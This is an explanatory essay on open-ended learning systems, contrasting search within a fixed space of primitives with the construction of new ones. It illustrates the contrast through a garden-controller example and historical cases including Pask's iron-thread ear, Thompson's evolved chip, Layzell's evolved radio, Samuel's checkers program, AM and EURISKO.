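# Open-ended learning systems: searching a fixed space, constructing new representations, and finding unanticipated functions

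## Searching a fixed set of possibilities and adding to it

An open-ended learning system is a machine or program that keeps producing results that are new to its observers and that they can learn from. Researchers have studied such systems since the 1950s. They have repeatedly asked whether a system that can build new units of description for itself can find functions that nobody planned, and whether a search through a fixed set of possibilities would have found the same functions anyway.

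Most learning systems search a set of possibilities that their designers fixed in advance. A chess program picks among legal moves, and a simple spam filter weighs words from a list. Other systems appear to add to the set while they run, by building a sensor, concept or piece of code that no designer supplied. People disagree about whether such systems really add anything.

A system's *representation* is the set of distinctions and building blocks it uses to describe its situation and candidate solutions. A *primitive* is a building block that the system uses as a unit, such as a sensor reading, a concept, a program instruction, or a feature. A *feature* is a quantity that the system computes from raw input and passes to later steps. A *fixed space* contains every candidate that can be built from a given set of primitives and rules for combining them. A *verifier*, such as a test suite or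 a proof checker, scores candidates or accepts and rejects them. The *search budget* is the number of candidates that the system has time to try.

In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003) use "primitive" more strictly, to mean a building block that no combination of other elements can yield. They compare primitives to the letters of an alphabet. Their example is the Khepera, a small research robot with sixteen light and infrared sensors, each of which can take 1,024 values. This alphabet is fixed, but it allows about 10^48 different combined readings.

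### Two sensors and sixteen rules

Suppose a controller uses two sensors to decide when to water a garden bed. Sensor A reads "yes" when the soil is dry, and sensor B reads "yes" in daylight. Together they distinguish four situations: dry and light, dry and dark, wet and light, and wet and dark. A rule assigns "water" or "don't water" to each situation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules, from "never water" to "always water". These 16 rules make up the whole fixed space. The verifier is the gardener's record of whether watering was right each time.

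Now suppose that watering is right exactly when the soil is dry and there is no frost. Neither sensor responds to frost, so the controller gets the same two readings on a dry night with frost as on a dry night without it. Each of the 16 rules therefore gives the same answer on both nights and is wrong on one of them. A better search method won't help, because the rules are few enough to check by hand and none of them is right. Cariani (1998), writing about machines that choose their own sensors, made the general point that if a classifier's features lack the necessary information, "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem".

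How much this gap matters depends on the weather. If frost is rare, "water when dry" is wrong on only a handful of nights a year, and the gardener may never care. If frost came every night and never by day, the daylight sensor would also indicate frost, and "water when dry and light" would be perfect. The controller lacks a distinction only where frost varies independently of dryness and daylight.

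The gap produces contradictions in the gardener's record. Watering on a dry night is right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, even though the readings are identical. A system could take such contradictions as a sign that its representation is too limited. But a faulty sensor or a careless gardener would also produce them, so they don't prove that a third quantity exists or show what it is.

There are two ways to enlarge the controller's vocabulary. The first is to give "A and not B" (dry and dark) its own name, D. This is convenient if the phrase comes up often, but it adds no rule, because anyone can rewrite a rule containing D with A and B, and the rewritten version was already among the 16.

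The other way is to install a frost sensor, C. The controller can then distinguish eight situations, which allows 2^8 = 256 rules. Sixteen of these are the old rules, which ignore frost. The other 240 respond to frost in at least one situation, and they include the right rule and 239 wrong ones. In general, *n* yes/no sensors give 2^*n* situations and 2^(2^*n*) rules, so each extra sensor squares the number of rules. A fourth sensor brings it to 65,536 and a fifth to about 4.3 billion.

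### Three grades of novelty

The example shows three grades of novelty. *Recombination* is a new arrangement of existing primitives, as when the controller replaces "water when dry" with "water when dry or dark". A *definable new primitive* is a new unit that someone could write out in full with the old ones, as with D. A *non-definable new primitive* makes a distinction that no combination of the old primitives can make, as with the frost sensor. Cariani (1997), in *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, contrasted new strings of old letters with new letters in the alphabet, and proposed a way for an outside observer to tell them apart. The system has only recombined if the observer can still predict it with the old set of observable quantities, but has gained a dimension if the observer has to add an independent one.

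Logicians have a more precise test for "definable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on definitions gives two traditional requirements for a definition that introduces a new term. Under *eliminability*, every formula containing the new term must have an equivalent in the old language. Under *conservativeness*, the definition must not make any statement in the old language provable that wasn't provable before. D meets both. The article adds that a defined predicate can still be a new conceptual resource, even though the enlarged language expresses no new truth-conditions. This seems to describe D, which may well be a new concept even though it adds no new rule.

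Pointing, by contrast, can give a language a name for something it had no means of picking out. When someone says "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie," there may be no way to paraphrase "Charlie" in the old vocabulary. The frost sensor similarly gives the controller a new symbol that is tied directly to the world rather than defined in terms of the old ones.

Both kinds of definability are relative to a starting language, as the encyclopedia stresses for its two criteria. Frost is non-definable for a controller with sensors only for dryness and daylight, but for one that already has a thermometer, "frost" is just a name for readings below zero. Whether a primitive is new therefore depends on what the system had to begin with.

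Researchers in artificial life, who build software and hardware with lifelike behaviour, classify novelty differently. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, argue that novelty makes no sense without a model of the system, and sort it into variation, innovation and emergence. Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, renames and adapts these classes. Exploratory novelty, such as longer limbs on a simulated creature, fits the observer's current model. Expansive novelty, such as legs on creatures that had only slithered, requires changing the model but uses familiar concepts. Transformational novelty, such as flight among creatures that had only moved on the ground, requires a new concept.

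These classes don't correspond one to one with the three grades above. Taylor points out that a system can show transformational novelty in behaviour while its genetic space stays fixed. The flying creature may be a new combination of the same genes, even though it transforms the observer's description of behaviour.

### What a new name is worth

D can be useful even though it adds no rule, because a search has a limited budget and what it can reach within that budget depends on *description length*, the length of the shortest way to write something down in a given language.

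Suppose the controller also runs a fan, which should be on when exactly one of the two sensors reads "yes". Using A, B, "and", "or" and "not", and ignoring brackets, the shortest expression for this rule has eight symbols: (A or B) and not (A and B). With D, the shortest has six: D or (B and not A). A program that tries every expression, shortest first, must test all 2,278 expressions of up to seven symbols before it reaches one with eight. With D, there are only 1,674 expressions of up to six symbols. If the program can test only 2,000 expressions, it finds the fan rule only if it has D, although both vocabularies can express the same 16 rules. Without D, it would still find the rule if it could test more expressions.

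Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, turn this idea into a formal test. They take a family of tasks and write L(*f*) for the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that the system can find within its budget, counting it as infinite if the system finds none. L′(*f*) is the same length after the system has added a new primitive. The primitive passes if it meets two conditions:

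- the cost of writing out the primitive in the old language, plus the sum of L′(*f*) over all tasks, is less than the sum of L(*f*);
- some tasks go from infinite length to finite length.

The first condition requires savings across a whole family of tasks, because a label for a single case nearly always shortens something. Writing out D takes four symbols and each use saves three, so two uses are enough for a net saving. The second condition describes what happened to the fan rule.

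Taken literally, the conditions do not fit together well. If any task was out of reach in the old language, the sum of L(*f*) is infinite, so the first condition holds automatically if the new primitive brings every task within reach and fails if even one stays out of reach. Presumably Cao and Yang mean the comparison to cover only tasks that the system could already solve. A bigger limitation is that the test can't score the frost sensor, because no expression in A and B describes frost. The test measures the worth of a new primitive only if the old language can define it, and most of the excitement is about primitives that fall outside that language.

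Description length is also an unreliable measure for small examples. Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that it is always relative to a method of description. This matters less for long data, because the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. That constant can outweigh everything else when the data are short. For example, a controller whose language had "exactly one of" built in would write the fan rule in three symbols, and D would not help with it.

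The best-measured evidence on the benefits of new names comes from inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples. In "predicate invention", the program introduces a relation that its input did not contain. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, illustrate this with a program that has to learn "grandparent" from "mother" and "father". Without invention, it needs four clauses, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, with 12 literals (atomic statements) in total. Inventing a relation equivalent to "parent" reduces this to three clauses and seven literals.

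Cropper and Morel define an invented predicate as *useful* when it permits a simpler solution and *necessary* when the hypothesis space holds no solution without it. A necessary predicate may still be definable in terms of the existing ones. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to learn to move to the right as many as 24 times, and the settings allowed at most five conditions in a clause. A long journey couldn't fit in a single clause, so the learner had to invent a predicate for a shorter run of moves and reuse it. The limit on clause length made this invention necessary, even though the robot already had all the information it needed about the world.

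The term "predicate invention" blurs the distinction between adding predicates that can be defined from existing ones and adding predicates that cannot. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) lists reasons for inventing predicates that range from simplifying complex rules to a vocabulary "insufficient to express the target theory". Simplifying a rule requires only a predicate definable from existing ones, but an insufficient vocabulary may require a new source of input, such as a frost sensor, or only a way around a limit on clause length.

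### Functions that nobody planned

A new representation is different from a new function. An *unanticipated function* is a use or ability that the designers neither specified nor foresaw. The term is incomplete until someone specifies who did not anticipate the function and what it is for.

Whether a behavior counts as unanticipated can depend on the observer. A gardener may be surprised that a watering controller has stopped watering on certain nights, while the electrician who fitted its frost sensor expected exactly that. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) define an open-ended process as one that, over an infinite horizon, keeps producing elements from time to time that an observer considers novel. This definition makes the dependence on the observer explicit, but it also means that an observer who knows little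 will find a great deal of open-endedness.

A part designed for one purpose can also serve another by accident. Biologists use the term *exaptation* when a structure that evolution selected for one property turns out to be useful for another. Bird and colleagues describe an electronic case in which Layzell used artificial evolution to wire transistors into oscillators, circuits that produce a steady repeating signal. The scoring also rewarded strong output of any kind, and some circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The experimenters had not planned to make a radio receiver, but the scoring rewarded it for its strong output.

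A system can still produce surprising results without new primitives. Bird and colleagues grant that an evolutionary search over parts the designer specified in advance can lead to "interesting and surprising designs". Taylor adds that a fixed, finite space may be so large that evolution could not visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. Cao and Yang think that today's AI is mostly confined to fixed spaces, but they credit novel discoveries to systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeatedly altering and scoring them.

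New primitives don't guarantee a useful function, either. A third sensor that detected whether the gardener was wearing a hat would give the controller its 256 rules but would not improve its watering. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) notes that some early methods of predicate invention generated too many predicates, many of them useless. Allowing a system to invent predicates can also slow learning when none are needed. In one such case, Cropper and Morel's system took 91 seconds to learn to find a duplicate in a list, compared with 48 seconds for the version that could not invent predicates.

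### Three questions for the history

The distinction between searching and adding may not hold up. One objection is that a universal language already contains everything a system could define in it, and Taylor raises a related worry about the physical world. Physics and chemistry had always allowed flight and vision, so when evolution produced them, the novelty exposed a gap in somebody's model. Likewise, frost existed before the gardener had a sensor for it, and someone with a catalogue of every sensor on the market could describe buying C as one more choice from a fixed list. It is harder to say whether that description is useful to a system that has no catalogue.

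Unforeseen functions have appeared in some systems and not in others. New primitives can't fully explain the difference, since surprises also occur without them. Contact with the physical world may be part of the explanation. Bird and colleagues counted only two experimental systems that had built novel sensors by 2003, and both were physical devices: Layzell's circuits and the electrochemical ear that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in the 1950s. The size of the search budget and the choice of verifier may also matter.

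Adding to the set of possibilities also makes a system harder to predict and control. A gardener who has checked all 16 rules for the two-sensor controller knows the worst it can do, but that check covers none of the 240 rules that the frost sensor adds. Cao and Yang also argue that a fixed verifier cannot reliably judge a new primitive when part of the primitive's value lies in tasks that nobody can yet express. The gardener's record scores only watering, so it would not reflect the frost sensor's usefulness in showing when to cover the seedlings, or any harm the controller caused by using the sensor for something other than watering.

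## Physical devices that built their own sensors, 1958 to 2002

Gordon Pask's first learning machines had fixed inputs. Musicolour, a light show he first built in 1953, adapted to the musicians who played with it, but sound reached it only through a microphone and at most eight filters. Pask wanted to build a machine that would determine for itself what it responded to. Bird and Di Paolo describe in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* how he pursued this in the 1950s with Stafford Beer, an operations researcher at United Steel. Both men were interested in how a machine could adapt to disturbances its designer had not foreseen.

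Beer thought electronic parts were unsuitable because a designer has to specify what each one does, so he tried living material instead. One tank held water fleas that had eaten iron filings, so that electromagnets could influence them, but the uneaten filings eventually disrupted the colony. Another held millions of single-celled *Euglena*, which tended to lie still. Pask was more successful with a dish of iron salts.

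### Iron threads in a dish

Pask's cell consisted of small platinum electrodes in an acidic solution of ferrous sulphate, with a power source that could deliver only a limited current. Iron comes out of the solution at the more negative electrodes and forms metal threads where the most current flows. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so more of any later current flows through it. A thread that carries no current tends to dissolve again. Growing threads also put out thin side branches, most of which dissolve, leaving only the one on the path of greatest current. Since the total current is limited, a thread that gains current usually takes it from another, although several unstable neighbouring threads sometimes merge into a single structure.

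This gives the cell a simple memory. If the experimenter redistributes the current among the electrodes, a new network slowly replaces the old one. If the experimenter then restores the first distribution, the old network tends to grow back, and it grows faster the longer it had been stable. The threads also grew over barriers that Pask placed in the dish, and when he and Beer cut pieces out of them, the gap moved from one electrode towards the other until it closed.

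To train the cell, the experimenter connects one or more electrodes to an output device and raises the current supply whenever the device produces the wanted output. The extra current allows more growth but doesn't specify where or in what form. Threads are also sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the liquid. If responding to one of these makes the wanted output more likely, a structure that responds to it will tend to bring in more current and last. A detector can therefore form without the experimenter building it or knowing what it would look like.

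Pask (1960), in *The Natural History of Networks*, described a general version of such a system. It needs a malleable material and a limited flow of energy. Each time a signal travels along a path, the path carries signals more easily for a while, but the activity also drains the local energy supply, which shifts activity elsewhere. Pask argued that people should study these systems as an animal trainer would. A trainer can learn that a bun gets an elephant to stand up without knowing anything precise about how elephants work. Similarly, Pask could train an ear without knowing which threads it consisted of.

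### What the cell came to detect

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask suggested testing whether the cell could learn to respond to sound. He and Beer hung a microphone from an upstairs window and picked up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, London. Pask watched the cell and announced, "It's growing an ear." He described further experiments at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. One network first responded to a tone of 50 Hz and then, with more training, could tell 50 Hz from 100 Hz. Bird and colleagues put the training time at about half a day. Pask also grew one system that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity (pH).

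These results are poorly documented. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the cell. Pask went on studying such cells at the University of Illinois, but about fifty years after the first experiments, Bird and Di Paolo still lacked clear information about the details and knew of no independent replication. They give no error rates or count of failed attempts.

Another doubt concerns the microphone, because Beer's story doesn't explain how the sound got from the window into the dish. Cariani (1998) describes outside vibrations entering the liquid and acting on the threads. If so, the cell itself turned sound into an electrical response. If the microphone instead fed an electrical signal to the electrodes, Pask had supplied the sensor, and the cell had grown a filter that picked out some frequencies. That would still be impressive, but much closer to ordinary learning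 from a given input. The magnetism and pH results don't have this problem, though even less information about them survives.

The evidence that the threads grew is stronger than the evidence that they were trained. Bird and colleagues grew a copper thread on filter paper soaked in copper sulphate and sulphuric acid, but did not train it to detect anything. *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008), the catalogue of an exhibition of work inspired by Pask, reports that none of Pask's own works survived to be shown. The exhibition did include three glasses by the artist Richard Brown in which metal crystals compete for a shared current. Brown made them as artworks, without knowing of Pask's work, so they are independent evidence that metal structures compete in this way, but nobody trained them to respond to sound.

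### A circuit that measures time without a clock

Almost forty years later, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had an evolutionary program search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, a task much like the ear's. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, but the circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

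Telling the tones apart would have been trivial with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the input lasts about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not distinguish the tones.

The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specified a complete setting of the 100 cells. The program loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. A circuit's score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The next generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, and 49 offspring of the higher-scoring strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

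The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input to its output. Around generation 1,400, the output waveforms made no sense as digital logic, but they were mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 3,500, the circuit behaved as Thompson wanted, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

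In earlier attempts, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a 1, and those attempts failed. Scoring the average voltage instead rewarded very small improvements, which the evolutionary search needed to get started.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells affected the circuit's behaviour. Only about half of the 100 cells had a wired path to the output. He next looked for cells that he could hold at a constant value without changing the behaviour, and found that performance fell when he froze some of the cells with no wired path to the output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell attribute the circuit's timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance,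 which is the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in parts of the chip.

Thompson's circuit performed a function that the chip's designers had not provided for, using physical effects that digital designers normally exclude. But it did not gain a new sensor, because both tones arrived through an input that Thompson had chosen before the run. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, a proposal for robots with adaptable sensing, classes the result as combinatorial novelty, or recombination. That seems right for the sensing, but less obviously so for the circuit as a whole, because the official building blocks were the cells' logical functions, and these don't explain how the circuit works.

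### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a different testbed, the evolvable motherboard. Components plugged into it, and about 1,500 electronic switches connected them to one another. A computer could set the switches in under a millisecond. Layzell's program had to turn ten transistors into a 25 kHz oscillator. Engineers normally time an oscillator with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, and Layzell wanted to do without them.

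In preliminary runs, he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. This did not work, because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate at all. He therefore began to reward the strength of any output, even noise. The full scoring rule for frequencies above 60 Hz was:

score = *a* + *k* × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − average frequency|)

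Here *a* is the average amplitude and *k* is a constant. The frequencies come from 20 samples over 2 milliseconds. A circuit that oscillates steadily at 20 kHz, 5 kHz below the target, gets *k* × 20 from the second part of the rule. If its readings vary between 16 and 24 kHz with the same average, it gets two thirds of that. At 60 Hz or below, only the amplitude counts, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains can't add to a circuit's frequency score.

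Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

Some other circuits, the accidental radio receivers, also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The scoring rule used only 2 milliseconds of output at a time. A radio signal from a nearby computer could stay steady for that long, so these circuits earned points for frequency as well as amplitude.

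To pick up such signals, a circuit needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the signal. The printed tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The evolutionary process produced this aerial, and the case for a self-built sensor depends on that. Bird and colleagues later corrected an editing error in the printed version of their 2003 paper, which gave the impression that they had set up the aerial themselves.

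To support their explanation, Bird and Layzell report that when someone held a hand close to one of the non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up, and that the voltage fell again if the person was earthed. This is good evidence for the high impedance but weaker evidence that the signals came from the computers, and they report no test with the computers switched off. They write cautiously that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

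An oscillator needs no input, so the radio circuits had gained a new channel to the outside world. They made little use of it, though, and the scoring never required them to tell one radio signal from another. By contrast, Pask's ear, if the reports are right, learned through training to distinguish two tones.

### Three conditions, and whether a simulation could meet them

Bird and Layzell conclude that selection can shape a device into a new sensor only if the device operates in the physical world and its parts have no fixed role and are sensitive to many kinds of influence. The iron solution in Pask's cell had no assigned function. Layzell's transistors had a conventional use, but the experiment did not restrict them to it.

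Two successes are weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody removed one condition at a time to see whether new sensors stopped appearing. The three conditions also can't be sufficient, because Thompson's chip arguably met them all and still used only the input Thompson had given it. Whether a device builds a new sensor evidently also depends on what the scoring rewards and on what happens to be nearby, such as computers that emit radio waves.

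Bird and Layzell make the bolder claim that simulated evolution can choose only among interactions the programmer has put in. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of a sensor and, to keep the computation manageable, includes only the parts of the environment that seem relevant. Bird and Layzell deny that a real device chooses from such a list. In their view, the world contains infinitely many disturbances, and the device itself determines which of them become useful stimuli.

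Thompson's chip had 2^1,800 possible settings, and Layzell's switches also allowed a huge but finite number. But nobody had listed which influences each setting would respond to. Pask's cell didn't even have a list of possible structures, because its threads grew through a liquid.

Two of Layzell's simulations help to test the claim. In one, he modelled an evolved oscillator with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, and the simulated version did not oscillate. In the other, he modelled circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them. The oscilloscope had been providing a path to 0 volts through its internal resistance of 10 million ohms. When he added a resistance to the simulation to represent it, the simulated circuit worked. A simulation can therefore reproduce this kind of effect once somebody knows about it, but before the experiment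 nobody would have thought to include the measuring instrument as a component.

In principle, a simulation could get around this by modelling the electromagnetic fields in the whole laboratory, including the computers and every track on the board. Radio reception would then follow from the general equations, even if the programmer had never thought about radios. Running such a model thousands of times would take an enormous amount of computation, and it would still leave out heat, vibration and chemistry unless the programmer added them. This supports Bird and Layzell's claim that simulating new sensors is "practically impossible", but not their stronger claim that only physical systems can ever construct such sensors. Bird and colleagues are more careful in the 2003 paper, where they say it is undecided whether a purely computational process can generate new primitives, a question that Cariani's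 theory of new primitives addresses. Simulated evolution has produced other kinds of results that its programmers didn't expect.

### The price of freedom

The same openness made the evolved circuits unreliable. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Reloading the circuit onto the board restored it, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order produced.

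Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones had a smaller effect, but it still changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. For a 25 kHz oscillator, that is a shift of up to 7.5 kHz, whereas the successful circuits had been within 0.25 kHz of the target. Thompson's circuit may well have a similar weakness, because it relies on unintended interactions between neighbouring cells, and these are likely to vary from chip to chip.

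Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that live in very stable surroundings and become highly specialised. This suggests that varying the conditions during evolution would partly solve the problem, because only circuits that could cope with the variation would score well. An experimenter could switch between several chips or change the room temperature between trials, but would have to know what to vary, and few people would have thought of a soldering iron across the room. The other option is to restrict the parts to their conventional behaviour. Bird and Layzell accept that this makes circuits easier to understand, but it also removes the opportunity to build new sensors. Varying the conditions would remove some of that opportunity too. If Layzell had moved the board to a different room for every trial, the circuits could not have relied on the computers in any one room.

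Braccini finds that little work has followed Pask's and Thompson's experiments, mainly because the physical material of a robot's sensors can't readily change. Most work on "sensor evolution" only adjusts the number, position or range of sensors the designer has already chosen. One robot could reshape the tool at the end of its arm by extruding hot-melt adhesive, but Braccini considers the method expensive and too closely tied to its material and purpose.

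Braccini proposes adding a "metasensor" to an existing robot rather than growing new hardware. This extra layer would contain many general-purpose sensors connected to an adaptable network. One candidate is an electric field sensor that covers 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. The network would search for a useful interpretation of all the signals and pass it to the robot's normal inputs, leaving the robot's control software unchanged. This should be easier to build than a dish of iron threads and less sensitive to nearby electrical equipment. Braccini has not yet tested it on a robot, and designers would still choose the sensors.

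## Programs that invented concepts, 1959 to 1984

A checkers program can read every square of the board but may still lack a good way to describe what it reads. Arthur Samuel of IBM ran into this problem in the 1950s with a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of measurements, which Samuel called terms. One of them was mobility, roughly the number of squares a player could move to.

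### A list of 38 terms

Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described how his program learned the weights of the terms it used to score positions. The program saved the score of each position it met and compared it, a move later, with a score based on looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the program had probably undervalued the earlier position, so the terms that had counted in its favour tended to gain weight. After the program had played 28 games against a second version of itself, people called it a better-than-average player.

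Samuel had written a list of 38 terms, not counting the difference in pieces, which he handled separately. The program used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. After every move, it put a mark against the active term that had agreed least with the corrections. A term with eight marks went to the end of the reserve list, and the term at the front of that list took its place. The list allows about 22 billion different sets of 16 terms, but the program could not add new terms to it.

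Eleven of the 38 terms were combinations of two simpler terms, such as "A and not B". They have the same form as D, the name for "dry and dark" in the garden example, and can be rewritten using the simpler terms. The 27 simple terms could form 1,404 such combinations, but Samuel included only a small fraction of them at a time.

Samuel wanted the program to generate its own terms, but "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". He also had trouble finding terms himself. He tried and failed to define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, and he had discovered some of the terms on his list more or less by accident. In 1967, his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* listed the lack of a way to generate terms first among the program's "most glaring defects" and reported no progress on it. The program learned quickly and then levelled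 off, which he blamed on the limits of his list.

By then Samuel had replaced the weighted sum with tables that recorded how groups of terms behaved together. The value of one term could depend on the others, which allowed many more scoring rules with the same terms. The tables disappointed him too. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that even players below master level had learned to steer the program into positions it handled badly. He thought he should have found a way for experts to tell it how they reasoned, and he called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of a good method.

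### Features cut out of letters

*A Pattern-Recognition Program That Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts Its Own Operators* (Uhr and Vossler, 1961) described a program that made its own features. It had to recognise hand-printed letters on a grid of 20 × 20 cells, each either inked or empty. Each feature was a patch of 5 × 5 cells, with each cell set to match ink, no ink, or either. The program slid each patch across the letter and recorded how often and roughly where it matched.

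To make a new patch, the program copied a random part of the letter it was examining. It then relaxed the requirement on empty cells next to the ink, and on some of the remaining cells at random, so that small distortions would not prevent a match. It could also build a feature by applying one of 16 logical or arithmetic operations to two existing measurements, and it could use the result in further combinations.

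A feature gained weight if, on its own, it would have picked the right letter over a similar wrong one. The program replaced features whose success score fell too low. It also credited half of a combination's score to its two components, so a component with little direct use could survive because the combination depended on it.

The program recognised about 70% to 80% of the letters in the later sets of a five-letter test when it used 48 patches that Uhr and Vossler had designed by hand. When it had to build combinations from single cells instead, it recognised little more than 30%. With patches it had made itself, it recognised 97% of familiar examples and 70% of new ones from a ten-letter alphabet. The tests differed too much for a close comparison. A faster version later recognised 96% of new examples from the full alphabet, but 55% of new samples of Arabic handwriting.

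The run with single cells is the most informative. The cells contain all the information in the image, and combinations of them could in principle express any patch, but the program lacked a way to reach the useful combinations in the time it had. There are 3^25, or about 847 billion, possible patches, and copying from real letters directed the search towards patches that were likely to match something. Samuel had no equivalent method, because a program cannot cut mobility out of a checkerboard and use it elsewhere.

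### AM: from sets to prime numbers

Douglas Lenat's *AM* (1976) described a program of the same name that looked for new concepts in elementary mathematics. The program started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and operations on them, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Each concept had about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots were blank at the start. AM worked only by filling them in, and it created new concepts in the process.

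AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, with reasons for each. It repeatedly took the task with the best supporting reasons, and the heuristics then carried out that task and proposed more. Other heuristics estimated how interesting each concept was. AM dropped the dull concepts, kept the mildly interesting ones as entries under an existing concept, and gave the most interesting ones a form of their own, with dozens of new blanks to fill.

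AM's route to prime numbers began with the equality of sets. AM searched for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to loosen any condition that nearly everything fails, and the loosened version of equality held whenever two sets had the same number of members. A set containing a cup and a spoon now matched one containing a cat and a dog. This is a rudimentary idea of number, since "two" is what all such sets have in common.

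AM later arrived at multiplication. A second heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication leads from a number to its divisors. A third was to look at the inputs for which a function gives extreme results. This led AM to numbers with very few divisors, the primes, such as 13, which has only 1 and itself. It also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat had not thought about before.

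AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. It could not prove this or anything else, and on its own it found nothing that mathematicians did not already know.

The chain looks less impressive given how Lenat recommended finding such heuristics. He suggested starting from a known discovery, working backwards, and writing down whatever rule would have led to it, and he used primes as his example. The heuristics may therefore have implicitly contained the mathematics already. But in one test, AM was almost as productive when he gave it a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, which suggests that the heuristics were fairly general. The starting concepts also helped AM a lot. Seven years later, in *EURISKO*, a paper on AM's successor, Lenat attached little significance to the discovery of arithmetic because AM already had the concept of a "bag", a collection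 in which the same item can appear more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum or product, such as 2, 2 and 3 for the product 12.

It is also unclear what the interest scores measured. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, points out that a machine can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms, but that it is hard to say which ones mathematicians will find interesting and how far that depends on the social history of mathematics. AM's rules may have captured general principles, or just the taste of the people whose discoveries Lenat had studied.

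AM eventually stalled. Its early definitions were a couple of lines long, but later ones ran to half a page, and changing them rarely produced anything sensible. At first, Lenat attributed this to AM using heuristics meant for sets after it had moved into number theory. It could invent concepts but had no way to invent heuristics for working with them.

### EURISKO and the fleet

EURISKO, which Lenat began planning in 1976, was meant to fix this by treating each heuristic as a concept, so that a heuristic could examine and change other heuristics or itself. At first the results were terrible, because each rule consisted of two large blocks of code, an "if" part and a "then" part, and almost any change broke them. Over six years, Lenat divided these blocks among dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce rules that worked.

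EURISKO had a general rule to broaden anything that had often succeeded. In one experiment, it applied this rule to a heuristic called H12 by making a copy with an "and" changed to "or" in its first, quick test of relevance. The copy passed this test much more often than H12 but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of the surviving rules was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

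EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game. In the game's tournament, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 concepts. The program simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the project had played the game before.

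Most other players brought about 20 large ships, which the game's designers had concluded from a computer model was the best choice. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left. The fleet also included a tiny boat that enemies could not hit. EURISKO had found this use for a small boat by accident, when a lifeboat in an otherwise awful fleet survived round after round.

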